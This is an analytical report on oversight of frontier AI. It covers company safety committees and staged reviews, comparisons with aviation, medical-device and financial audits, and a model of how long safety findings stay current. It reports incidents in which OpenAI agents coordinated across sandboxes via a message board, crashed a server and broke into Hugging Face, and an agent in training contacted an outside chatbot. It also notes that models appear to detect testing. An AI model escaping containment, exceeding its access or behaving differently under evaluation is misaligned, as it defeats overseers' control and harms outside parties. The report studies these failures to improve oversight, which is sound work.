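This is the best public evidence that a committee has slowed the release of frontier models. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or why, so outsiders can't tell whether it prevented a serious mistake or only asked for minor additions to the documentation.

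### What the committee may not have known

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test, because the danger arose months before any launch. Not For Private Gain traces the events from 12 May, when OpenAI's agents began using an improvised message board to communicate between sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to keep them apart. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

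Eight weeks passed between the first messages and the decision to resume. That was plenty of time for a committee to meet, but no public evidence shows whether anyone told it about the earlier failures. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. OpenAI did not plan to release the main model involved, so a committee that hears mainly about upcoming launches would have been poorly placed to prevent what happened.

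The members are also part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they had their own staff. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general that it would give the nonprofit reasonable personnel and resources, but the agreement for this support is not public. Without staff, committee members have to rely on summaries from the people they are supposed to oversee.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined to help with oversight and asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His expertise should make the committee less likely to accept weak technical arguments.

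The appointment also met OpenAI's promise to add a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, points out that this still leaves nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors on both boards. Two of those nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. None of this proves that these directors would put money before safety. But if the nonprofit's board disagreed with the company's, most of its directors would be disagreeing with a board they also sit on.

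### Reviews before staff use and before release

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model leaves research and another before its public release. It set out the arrangement on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises:

1. During research, the model stays in an isolated environment, and OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring.
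2. Before wide staff use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real coding work. After this review, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.
3. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and looks again at any alarms the model set off during staff use.

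Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

The review before staff use is the more important change because it happens before the model can access the company's own systems. A committee that reviews a model only for launch sees it after employees have used it for weeks. The earlier review would still not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during research.

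OpenAI wants these decisions to rest eventually on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI says structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so reviewers will probably have to work with something less rigorous for now.

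A good safety case would greatly help a part-time committee. The developer has to show why the model is safe, so the committee does not have to discover a fault by itself, and members can challenge a written argument step by step. OpenAI both writes and judges the argument, which is an obvious weakness.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group does much of the internal review. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, this group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's committee oversees those decisions. The Safety Advisory Group can also check decisions in the new staged reviews.

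The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to stop letting its leadership overrule the Safety Advisory Group. That would let people who know the model stop a launch the same day, but they would still be employees whom the leadership could replace. Sending every rejected recommendation to Kolter's committee before the launch would be a smaller change and might work nearly as well.

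OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year and to update it before any model reached the "Critical" level. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not revised it for 17 months, although the company had already made a preliminary finding that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. An internal committee can therefore also end up applying rules written for older models, even though its company could change them quickly.

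These groups also depend on employees who are willing to report problems. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to both groups a week after OpenAI dismissed the three from its safety and alignment staff. They say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They have a stake in the dispute and acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. But if even some of their former colleagues have become more cautious, the committee will hear less, and it has few other ways to find out what is going wrong.

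### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives outsiders a say in who sits on its board, but not over each model. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors they can elect rises over time and as Anthropic raises money. According to Anthropic, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors in consultation with it.

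The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees are entitled to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business.

None of these powers lets the trustees vote on a release. If they think a model is too dangerous, they can advise against releasing it. If Anthropic ignores them, they can replace directors and hope that the new board will overrule management. By then the model would probably be on sale. The Trust is better suited to a slow problem, such as a company weakening its safety policy year after year.

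A large enough majority of stockholders can also take away the Trust's powers by amending it without the trustees' consent, as *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. The Trust's defenders can reply that such a majority is hard to assemble and that using it would cause a scandal. That seems right while investors are patient, but the Trust is meant to work when safety costs them a lot of money.

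The trustees are more independent than OpenAI's committee but have much less control over releases. No public record shows them removing a director over safety.

### Panels that companies bypassed or disbanded

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major models before use. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described the episode to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

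Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, testified in Musk's lawsuit about a release that involved this board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports her view that the model posed no huge risk, but the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful." Precedent is a fair reason to care about a test that did little harm, because if staff can skip a review when the stakes are low, they may do the same under pressure to launch something dangerous.

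On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. Google had wanted a politically broad group, but political breadth can also lead people to reject a panel.

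Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, got more out of its outside ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. Three years later, Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers to stop school shootings, although most of the board had voted against even a limited police trial. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The members had no veto in either case, but they could embarrass the company by leaving.

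Meta's Oversight Board has more formal power. Meta has promised to follow the board's rulings on whether individual posts stay up, and funds it through a trust that Meta can't simply empty. A standard case can take up to 90 days and an urgent one up to 30. A board working at that speed could review an AI developer's policies but not each of its models.

OpenAI's newest panel is purely advisory. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, reported the company's plan for a Frontier Risk Council, in which experienced cyber defenders would work closely with its teams. The defenders may notice attacks that OpenAI's staff would not think of, but OpenAI is free to ignore their advice.

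### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the EU AI Office. The European Commission chooses up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers.

The panel's most distinctive power is to send a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for "systemic risk". The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission may then use its enforcement powers or do nothing.

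No qualified alert appears to have become public. That is weak evidence about the panel, because the Commission gained those powers only in August 2026 and could have done little about an earlier alert.

The panel can issue an alert without a harmonised standard or agreed pass mark, so it could warn about a danger that nobody had foreseen when the EU passed the Act. But its members mostly observe developers from outside. If they suspect something, they can ask the Commission to get information from a developer, which takes time. Without a reason for suspicion, they would probably have learned about the message board at OpenAI when everyone else did.

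### When a government overrules its advisers

In the United States, the FDA can approve a drug over its expert advisers' objections, as it did with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. On 6 November 2020, an advisory committee considered whether the drug's one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that it worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 through a faster route, on the grounds that the drug reduced a protein build-up in the brain that might predict a benefit to patients.

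Three advisers resigned in protest. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted its coverage of the drug the following year, and the manufacturer, Biogen, announced in January 2024 that it would discontinue it.

The FDA was entitled to disagree with its advisers, who can be wrong. Because the advisers had debated the evidence in public and voted on the record, doctors and insurers could see that the agency had overruled them and draw their own conclusions. If OpenAI's leadership rejected a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, a hospital using the company's model would probably never hear about it.

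### The missing public veto

No public evidence shows that a committee has permanently stopped the release of a frontier model. The two delays that Kolter described are the closest documented cases.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns from OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", explaining that it had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Kolter's committee may have taken part, but neither OpenAI's statement nor the NPR report credits it.

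Committees may be useful even though no veto has been made public. A company that expects a refusal may fix the model or drop it before the committee meets. Outsiders wouldn't know if this had happened or if the committee had approved everything.

### Whether a committee can keep up

One argument for committees is that they bring in people the product team lacks. Engineers who have spent months on a model want to release it, and their managers may have promised it to customers. A retired general may ask what happens if a hostile state steals the model, and a lawyer may ask who would be liable. A committee can also consider test results, audit findings and security problems together, which no single tester is asked to do. A decision to accept a risk on the public's behalf is also more legitimate when it is made by people whose bonuses don't depend on the release.

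These advantages depend on time and information. OpenAI made at least four public release decisions in the 11 weeks from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and a separate review before staff use could double that number. A committee that met once a quarter would miss most of these decisions.

Meeting more often would not let committees respond to dangers that develop within hours. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor detected this within 15 minutes, a person started checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. A board committee could not have convened in that time, so it could only have decided beforehand what the monitors should watch for and who was allowed to stop the job.

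A board with formal power can also fail to make its decisions last. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove the chief executive, but when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss him, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Piedmont Exedra reported that another director who voted for the dismissal was among the witnesses at the 2026 trial who suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

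The two agreements with the attorneys general make a similar collapse less likely in a dispute over one model, because delaying a launch by a month is a much smaller step than firing a popular chief executive. The information problem is easier to solve. A few full-time staff who answer only to the committee could read incident reports every day and talk to researchers without their managers present. Outside evaluators who already work inside a company, as METR's do at Anthropic, could brief the directors or trustees directly. Publishing the date and result of each review, without the technical details, would show outsiders how often a committee objects and whether the company acts on its objections.

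## How well certification and audits have worked in other fields

Outside checks on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured whether they prevent harm. Other industries have used certificates and audits for decades, and economists have tested one audit system in a randomised trial.

### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures what comes out of the plant's drains and chimneys, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. To keep auditors honest, the rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting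 Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The economists picked about half of 473 plants at random and, together with the regulator, changed the rules for them in 2009 and 2010:

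- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

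Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the values they reported were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the reform did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

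The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate this estimate, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punishes violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

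The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. For example, an auditor with a higher fee and no repeat checks could keep the extra money. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

The trial is good evidence that auditors tend to favour a company that chooses and pays them, even when the rules look strict. H.R. 9925 would let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, with safeguards, but Gujarat's old system had safeguards too. Repeat checks may be easier for AI than for factories, because a second team can test an exact copy of the model months later, whereas a factory's waste water changes every day.

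The trial offers less guidance on what AI auditors should measure. Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure ammonia in waste water and what the legal limit was, and the reform gave them a reason to report what they found. AI auditors have no such established measures for the most serious dangers. The study also had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year. If a government assigned AI auditors at random from only three or four qualified organisations, the same auditors would keep returning to the same developers.

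### The 737 MAX, PIP implants and mortgage ratings

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The plane had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. During development Boeing made MCAS several times more powerful, but some of the FAA staff responsible for judging its safety did not learn of the change. MCAS could act on the reading of a single sensor, and in October 2018 and March 2019 it acted on a faulty one. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

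A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency had not told it about problems they knew of. Congress then gave the FAA more control over who represents it and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with those representatives' work.

The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation can't be the whole explanation. But in this case, delegation left the FAA with an outdated understanding of the software before it certified the plane. AISI faced a similar risk with GPT-5.5 because it could not properly test the model's final safeguards.

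The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, which EU law treated as a high-risk device. PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone but filled many implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified PIP's quality system and visited the factory eight times in about ten years, but staff hid the industrial gel before visits. The EU's Court of Justice later noted that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. The purchase records could have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying far too little medical-grade gel for the number of implants it sold.

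The French regulator discovered unapproved gel in PIP breast implants in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then roughly 300,000 women had the implants. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that EU law had not imposed a general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, negligent in 2021. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a similar weakness because it covers an AI developer's procedures, not its models.

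Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies judged how likely investors were to get their money back from bundles of home loans. The banks that created the bundles paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency. Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of them.

Some of the credit rating agencies' mistakes were honest. Their models relied heavily on data from years when US house prices were rising, so the agencies underestimated how many borrowers could default at once. But research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that bias also played a part. At one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged mortgage securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers, and the size of the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

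More time would probably not have prevented the failures at the FAA, which spent about five years certifying the 737 MAX, or at TÜV Rheinland, which had ten years. The rating agencies kept up with a fast-moving market, but the ratings they gave investors were badly wrong.

### Aviation's safety record

Aviation is the usual example of certification working well, and Amodei modelled his proposal for AI on it. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. By that measure, flying became about 39 times safer, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

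Certification deserves some of the credit for safer flying, but it is hard to say how much because other things improved at the same time. Engines became more reliable, cockpits got systems that warn of nearby mountains and other aircraft, and airlines trained their crews to question a captain's mistakes. Independent investigators published the causes of major crashes. Regulators used the findings to tighten their requirements, and certification often applied the lesson from one crash to every later aircraft.

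A comparison between countries also suggests that safety depends on more than certifying the design. Airlines worldwide fly the same certified aircraft models, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk of death was more than 30 times as high in the group of countries with the worst records as in the group with the best. Maintenance, pilot training and supervision of airlines probably explain much of that difference. An AI certificate would have the same limit, since a hospital and a careless start-up could use the same certified model very differently.

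### How long certification takes

The FAA says that certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years, and that a new version of an existing type usually takes three to five. Manufacturers can accept this because a successful design sells for decades. Boeing still makes versions of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's top model for 75 days. Certifying it would have taken longer than that even if the process were ten times faster than a three-year aircraft certification.

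The EU's experience with medical devices shows the risk of tightening rules before there are enough certifiers. The EU replaced its medical-device law in 2017, partly because of the PIP breast-implant fraud. The certifiers, called notified bodies, must now make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of its products, which would have made that fraud much harder. They also had to reapply for approval under stricter conditions, and the first won approval in January 2019, about 20 months after the law entered into force.

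Medical device manufacturers were supposed to replace their old EU certificates by May 2024. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates. The EU feared that hospitals would run short of devices, so in 2023 it extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others.

The extension kept useful devices on the market, but it also let manufacturers sell them for years longer without passing the stricter assessment. The AI Act will depend on some of the same notified bodies.

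### Financial audits since Enron

The US energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Andersen had been earning slightly more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. Chief executives must personally vouch for their company's accounts. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the non-profit that Brundage and colleagues want to copy for AI.

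Companies still pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years, and by law it must publish a report on each inspection. It reports the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed off on the accounts without enough evidence. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest results for audits of public companies, and *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) gives those for brokerage firms.

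| Audits inspected | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public companies, all audit firms | 38% | 23% |
| Public companies, the four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Public companies, non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |
| Brokerage firms | Over 75% | 66% |

In 2023, inspectors found deficiencies in 46% of the public company audits they reviewed, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). That is a high rate for a system that had been running for two decades. However, inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rate doesn't represent all audits. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. In a group of 312 audits reviewed in 2025, only one led a company to restate its accounts, according to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession.

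The sharp improvement in 2025 may not be entirely real. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the four largest firms' deficiency rate down to between 14% and 17%, not 8%. It puts the odds of a fall this large happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, reports that Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

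Over the same period, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the blog post speculates that the board or the SEC removed some of them. The PCAOB's chairman says the organisation is still working out what caused the improvement. Other countries did not see an improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024.

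If the improvement is real, it is evidence for regular inspections with published results. If inspectors became more lenient, the case is a warning for anyone designing a similar body for AI, because officials who control an inspection body's budget and appointments can weaken it without changing the law. The public can't easily find out which explanation is right, since most of the inspection process is confidential by law.

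### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has the closest thing to a track record for mandatory AI audits. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

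Five months after the law took effect, few employers seemed to be posting audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices for applicants. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applications, but the law doesn't cover all such software.

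Nobody outside these companies can tell how many are breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether its use meets any of these conditions, so two employers can use the same product and only one of them need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or isn't covered by it.

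Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a published audit showing bias could help applicants or federal officials bring a discrimination case that costs far more.

The audits themselves are of limited use. They compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool. Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues point out that many applicants' race or sex was missing from the data, and that including these applicants could often have pushed a tool's ratio below 0.8.

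Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the audits because the city appears to keep no public collection. Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one.

New York City has enforced its AI hiring law weakly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. When they made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department that enforces the law, which is a serious fault in a system that relies on complaints. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including asking employers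 to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

Most of these problems have little to do with the speed of AI development. The city could have required every employer that uses hiring software to register it, collected the audits in one place and set a minimum score. These measures would have worked just as well with newer tools.

### When outside checks worked

| Case | Who chose and paid the checker | How closely anyone checked the product | Consequence of a bad result |
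|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new rules | Random choice, central fund | Auditors took readings and engineers repeated a fifth of them | Fines, closure or loss of power |
| 737 MAX | Boeing employed many of the checkers | Closely, but partly from outdated information | The FAA could refuse to certify the plane |
| PIP implants | The manufacturer | The notified body never tested an implant | It could withdraw the certificate |
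| Mortgage ratings | The bank selling the security | Agencies relied on models and past data | The bank could try another agency |
| US company audits | Independent directors choose, the company pays | Auditors examine the accounts and the PCAOB rechecks a sample | Investors learn of it, and the PCAOB can fine careless auditors |
| New York hiring tools | The employer | Auditors often had incomplete data | None under this law |

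Who pays the auditor matters, but it is not the only factor. US companies pay their own auditors, yet restatements after PCAOB inspections are rare. Repeat checks by someone who does not rely on the first checker's word may matter at least as much. Gujarat's engineers took their own readings, and PCAOB inspectors re-examine the auditor's evidence. At PIP, a single surprise test of an implant could have uncovered the fraud.

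Audits also need to carry consequences for bad results. In Gujarat, honest audit reports reduced pollution mainly at the plants that had reason to fear penalties from the regulator. New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't penalize employers when an audit finds bias in their hiring software, so even an honest audit may not change what they do.

These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample, because failures such as PIP become famous while certification that keeps a bad product off the market leaves little evidence. Only the Gujarat case had a comparison group, so the reasons given for success or failure in the others are less certain.

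### Whether AI is too different

AI products change much faster than aircraft or breast implants, which is a strong reason not to copy the FAA's timetable. It is a weaker reason to reject company audits, because ordinary companies also change every day, and financial auditors deal with this by giving an opinion on a fixed period in the past. If an auditor finds that an AI developer skipped its own safety review in March, that finding is still true in December, even if the model is gone. But a board can't use it to decide whether to release a new model next week.

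AI failures are less well understood today than failures in other fields, as critics point out, but certifiers have approved other products before anyone understood how they could fail. Britain certified the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators repeatedly pressurized a whole fuselage in a water tank and found that ordinary flights could crack the metal. Later aircraft had to meet tougher requirements.

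Aviation regulators could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to examine. The same approach could work for many AI harms, such as a hiring tool that rejects too many women or an agent that deletes a customer's files. For a biological attack, regulators would need good evidence before the first failure, and aviation's record gives little reason to think they could get it.

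AI models may also detect when they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to do. Inspectors in other fields have faced similar problems. Plant operators in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits in advance, so they could run their pollution controls just for those visits. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road. Evaluators could similarly examine records of models' behaviour in real use, while protecting users' privacy.

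Volkswagen's emissions cheating was in one respect easier to investigate than similar behavior in an AI model would be, because its engineers had written the cheating software deliberately and investigators could find it in the code. A model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and researchers can't yet interpret its parameters well enough to rule this out.

People in aviation also learn from incidents that harm nobody. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, which cannot punish them. AI developers could learn from the break-in at Hugging Face in a similar way if an independent investigator had access to OpenAI's logs and published the causes.

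## Keeping a finding valid as models change

An investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face would describe the past, but a hospital deciding whether to use Claude next month needs a finding about the present. Such findings go out of date when the developer changes the product, or when somebody learns something new about a product that hasn't changed.

### What makes a finding expire

| What happens | Findings it can undo | Findings that probably survive |
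|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model | Nearly all test results | How the company guards its weights and makes decisions |
| It trains the same model further | How the model behaves and what it refuses | Security of the data centre |
| It adds tools, such as web access | "The model can't do this" | "The model can do this" |
| It changes the safeguards | How hard the model is to misuse | Tests of ability with the safeguards off |
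| Customers find a new use for it | Whether it suits their purpose | Tests of its general abilities |
| Somebody discovers a weakness | Confidence that the safeguards hold | Tests that never relied on the safeguards |

Claude Fable 5 is an example of the last row. Anthropic had not changed the model when researchers at Amazon found a narrow jailbreak. The testers had reported finding no universal jailbreak, and that was still true, but it no longer reassured the Commerce Department.

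A finding that a model has a dangerous capability tends to stay valid longer than a finding that it lacks one, because better tools only make a model more capable. A model that can't break into a network today may be able to next month with better tools, whereas a finding that it can holds until the developer retrains it. Developers and customers mostly want to rely on findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which tend to expire sooner.

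Brundage and colleagues count governance and safety culture among the slower-moving subjects of an audit. They list a model's behaviour through the API (the connection that customers' software uses) and gradual changes in its settings among the faster ones. An auditor can reasonably examine the slower subjects in depth once a year, but even these can change suddenly. After OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety and alignment staff, any earlier finding that employees felt free to report problems needed rechecking.

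### How much of the time a finding is current

Suppose a developer makes a material change every T days. A review takes R days, and the reviewers get a head start of L days before each release. If every change voids the last finding, the model is in service without a current finding for R − L days after each release, or for no time at all if the review finishes first. The share of time in service with a current finding is therefore

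1 − max(0, R − L) / T

and it never falls below zero.

If a developer changes its model every 60 days and a review takes 45 days, reviewers who start 30 days before release finish 15 days after it, and their finding is current 75% of the time. If they start at release, the share is 25%. Starting a day earlier has the same effect as shortening the review by a day, but doesn't require leaving out any tests. If the developer changes the model every 30 days instead, a review that starts 30 days before release produces a finding that is current only 50% of the time.

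A yearly audit does badly on this measure. If it is current when issued and a change voids it 60 days later, it covers about 16% of the year. Two such audits a year would cover about 33%. That is a good reason to use a yearly audit to examine the company's security and decision-making, and to test models separately.

The table uses Anthropic's actual 2026 release dates to show how this might work. It follows the top tier of Claude on general sale, which was Opus until June and then Fable, and again assumes 45-day reviews.

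| Model | Released | Days until the next | Share current with 30-day head start | Share current with no head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 70 | 79% | 36% |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 42 | 64% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 12 | 0% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 84 | 82% | 46% |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 69 | 78% | 35% |
| All five | | 277 | 74% | 32% |

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. The average gap was 55 days, for which the formula gives 73% with the head start and 19% without it. The 19% figure is too low because the gaps were uneven. A review of Opus 4.8 could lose at most 12 days of coverage, because Opus 4.8 was the top model for only that long.

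The table also assumes that reviewers are always available. With a 30-day head start, they would have reviewed Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 at the same time for about a month, which a small institute might not manage.

The calculation overstates the problem in some ways, because most changes undo only some findings and customers who stay with an older model can still use its review. It also understates the problem in other ways. The days without a current finding come right after release, when attackers first get the model, and the formula leaves out use by the developer's own staff before release. It also treats Fable 5 as one unchanged product for 84 days, although customers had no access for 19 of them and the model came back with new safeguards.

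The score does not measure the quality of a test. A three-day test that ends before release scores 100%, even if it establishes as little as Apollo did in its three days with GPT-6 Astra.

### Reviews that follow changes

Brundage and colleagues want a new release or a serious incident to trigger a review, regardless of the schedule. Someone has to decide which changes are large enough to require one. The developer knows most about the changes, but a review takes time and money, so it has a reason to call a change minor. Triggers that an outsider can check would help. For example, a contract could require a new review whenever the model gains access to the internet or scores more than an agreed amount higher on a fixed set of hacking tasks.

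They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically if a key condition fails. A finding might apply to one version of a model, running with a particular misuse filter and without web access. When OpenAI added always-on agents to Astra, a hospital relying on such a finding would have known to ask for a new one. With only an expiry date, like the four-year limit on some EU certificates, the hospital would have had no such warning.

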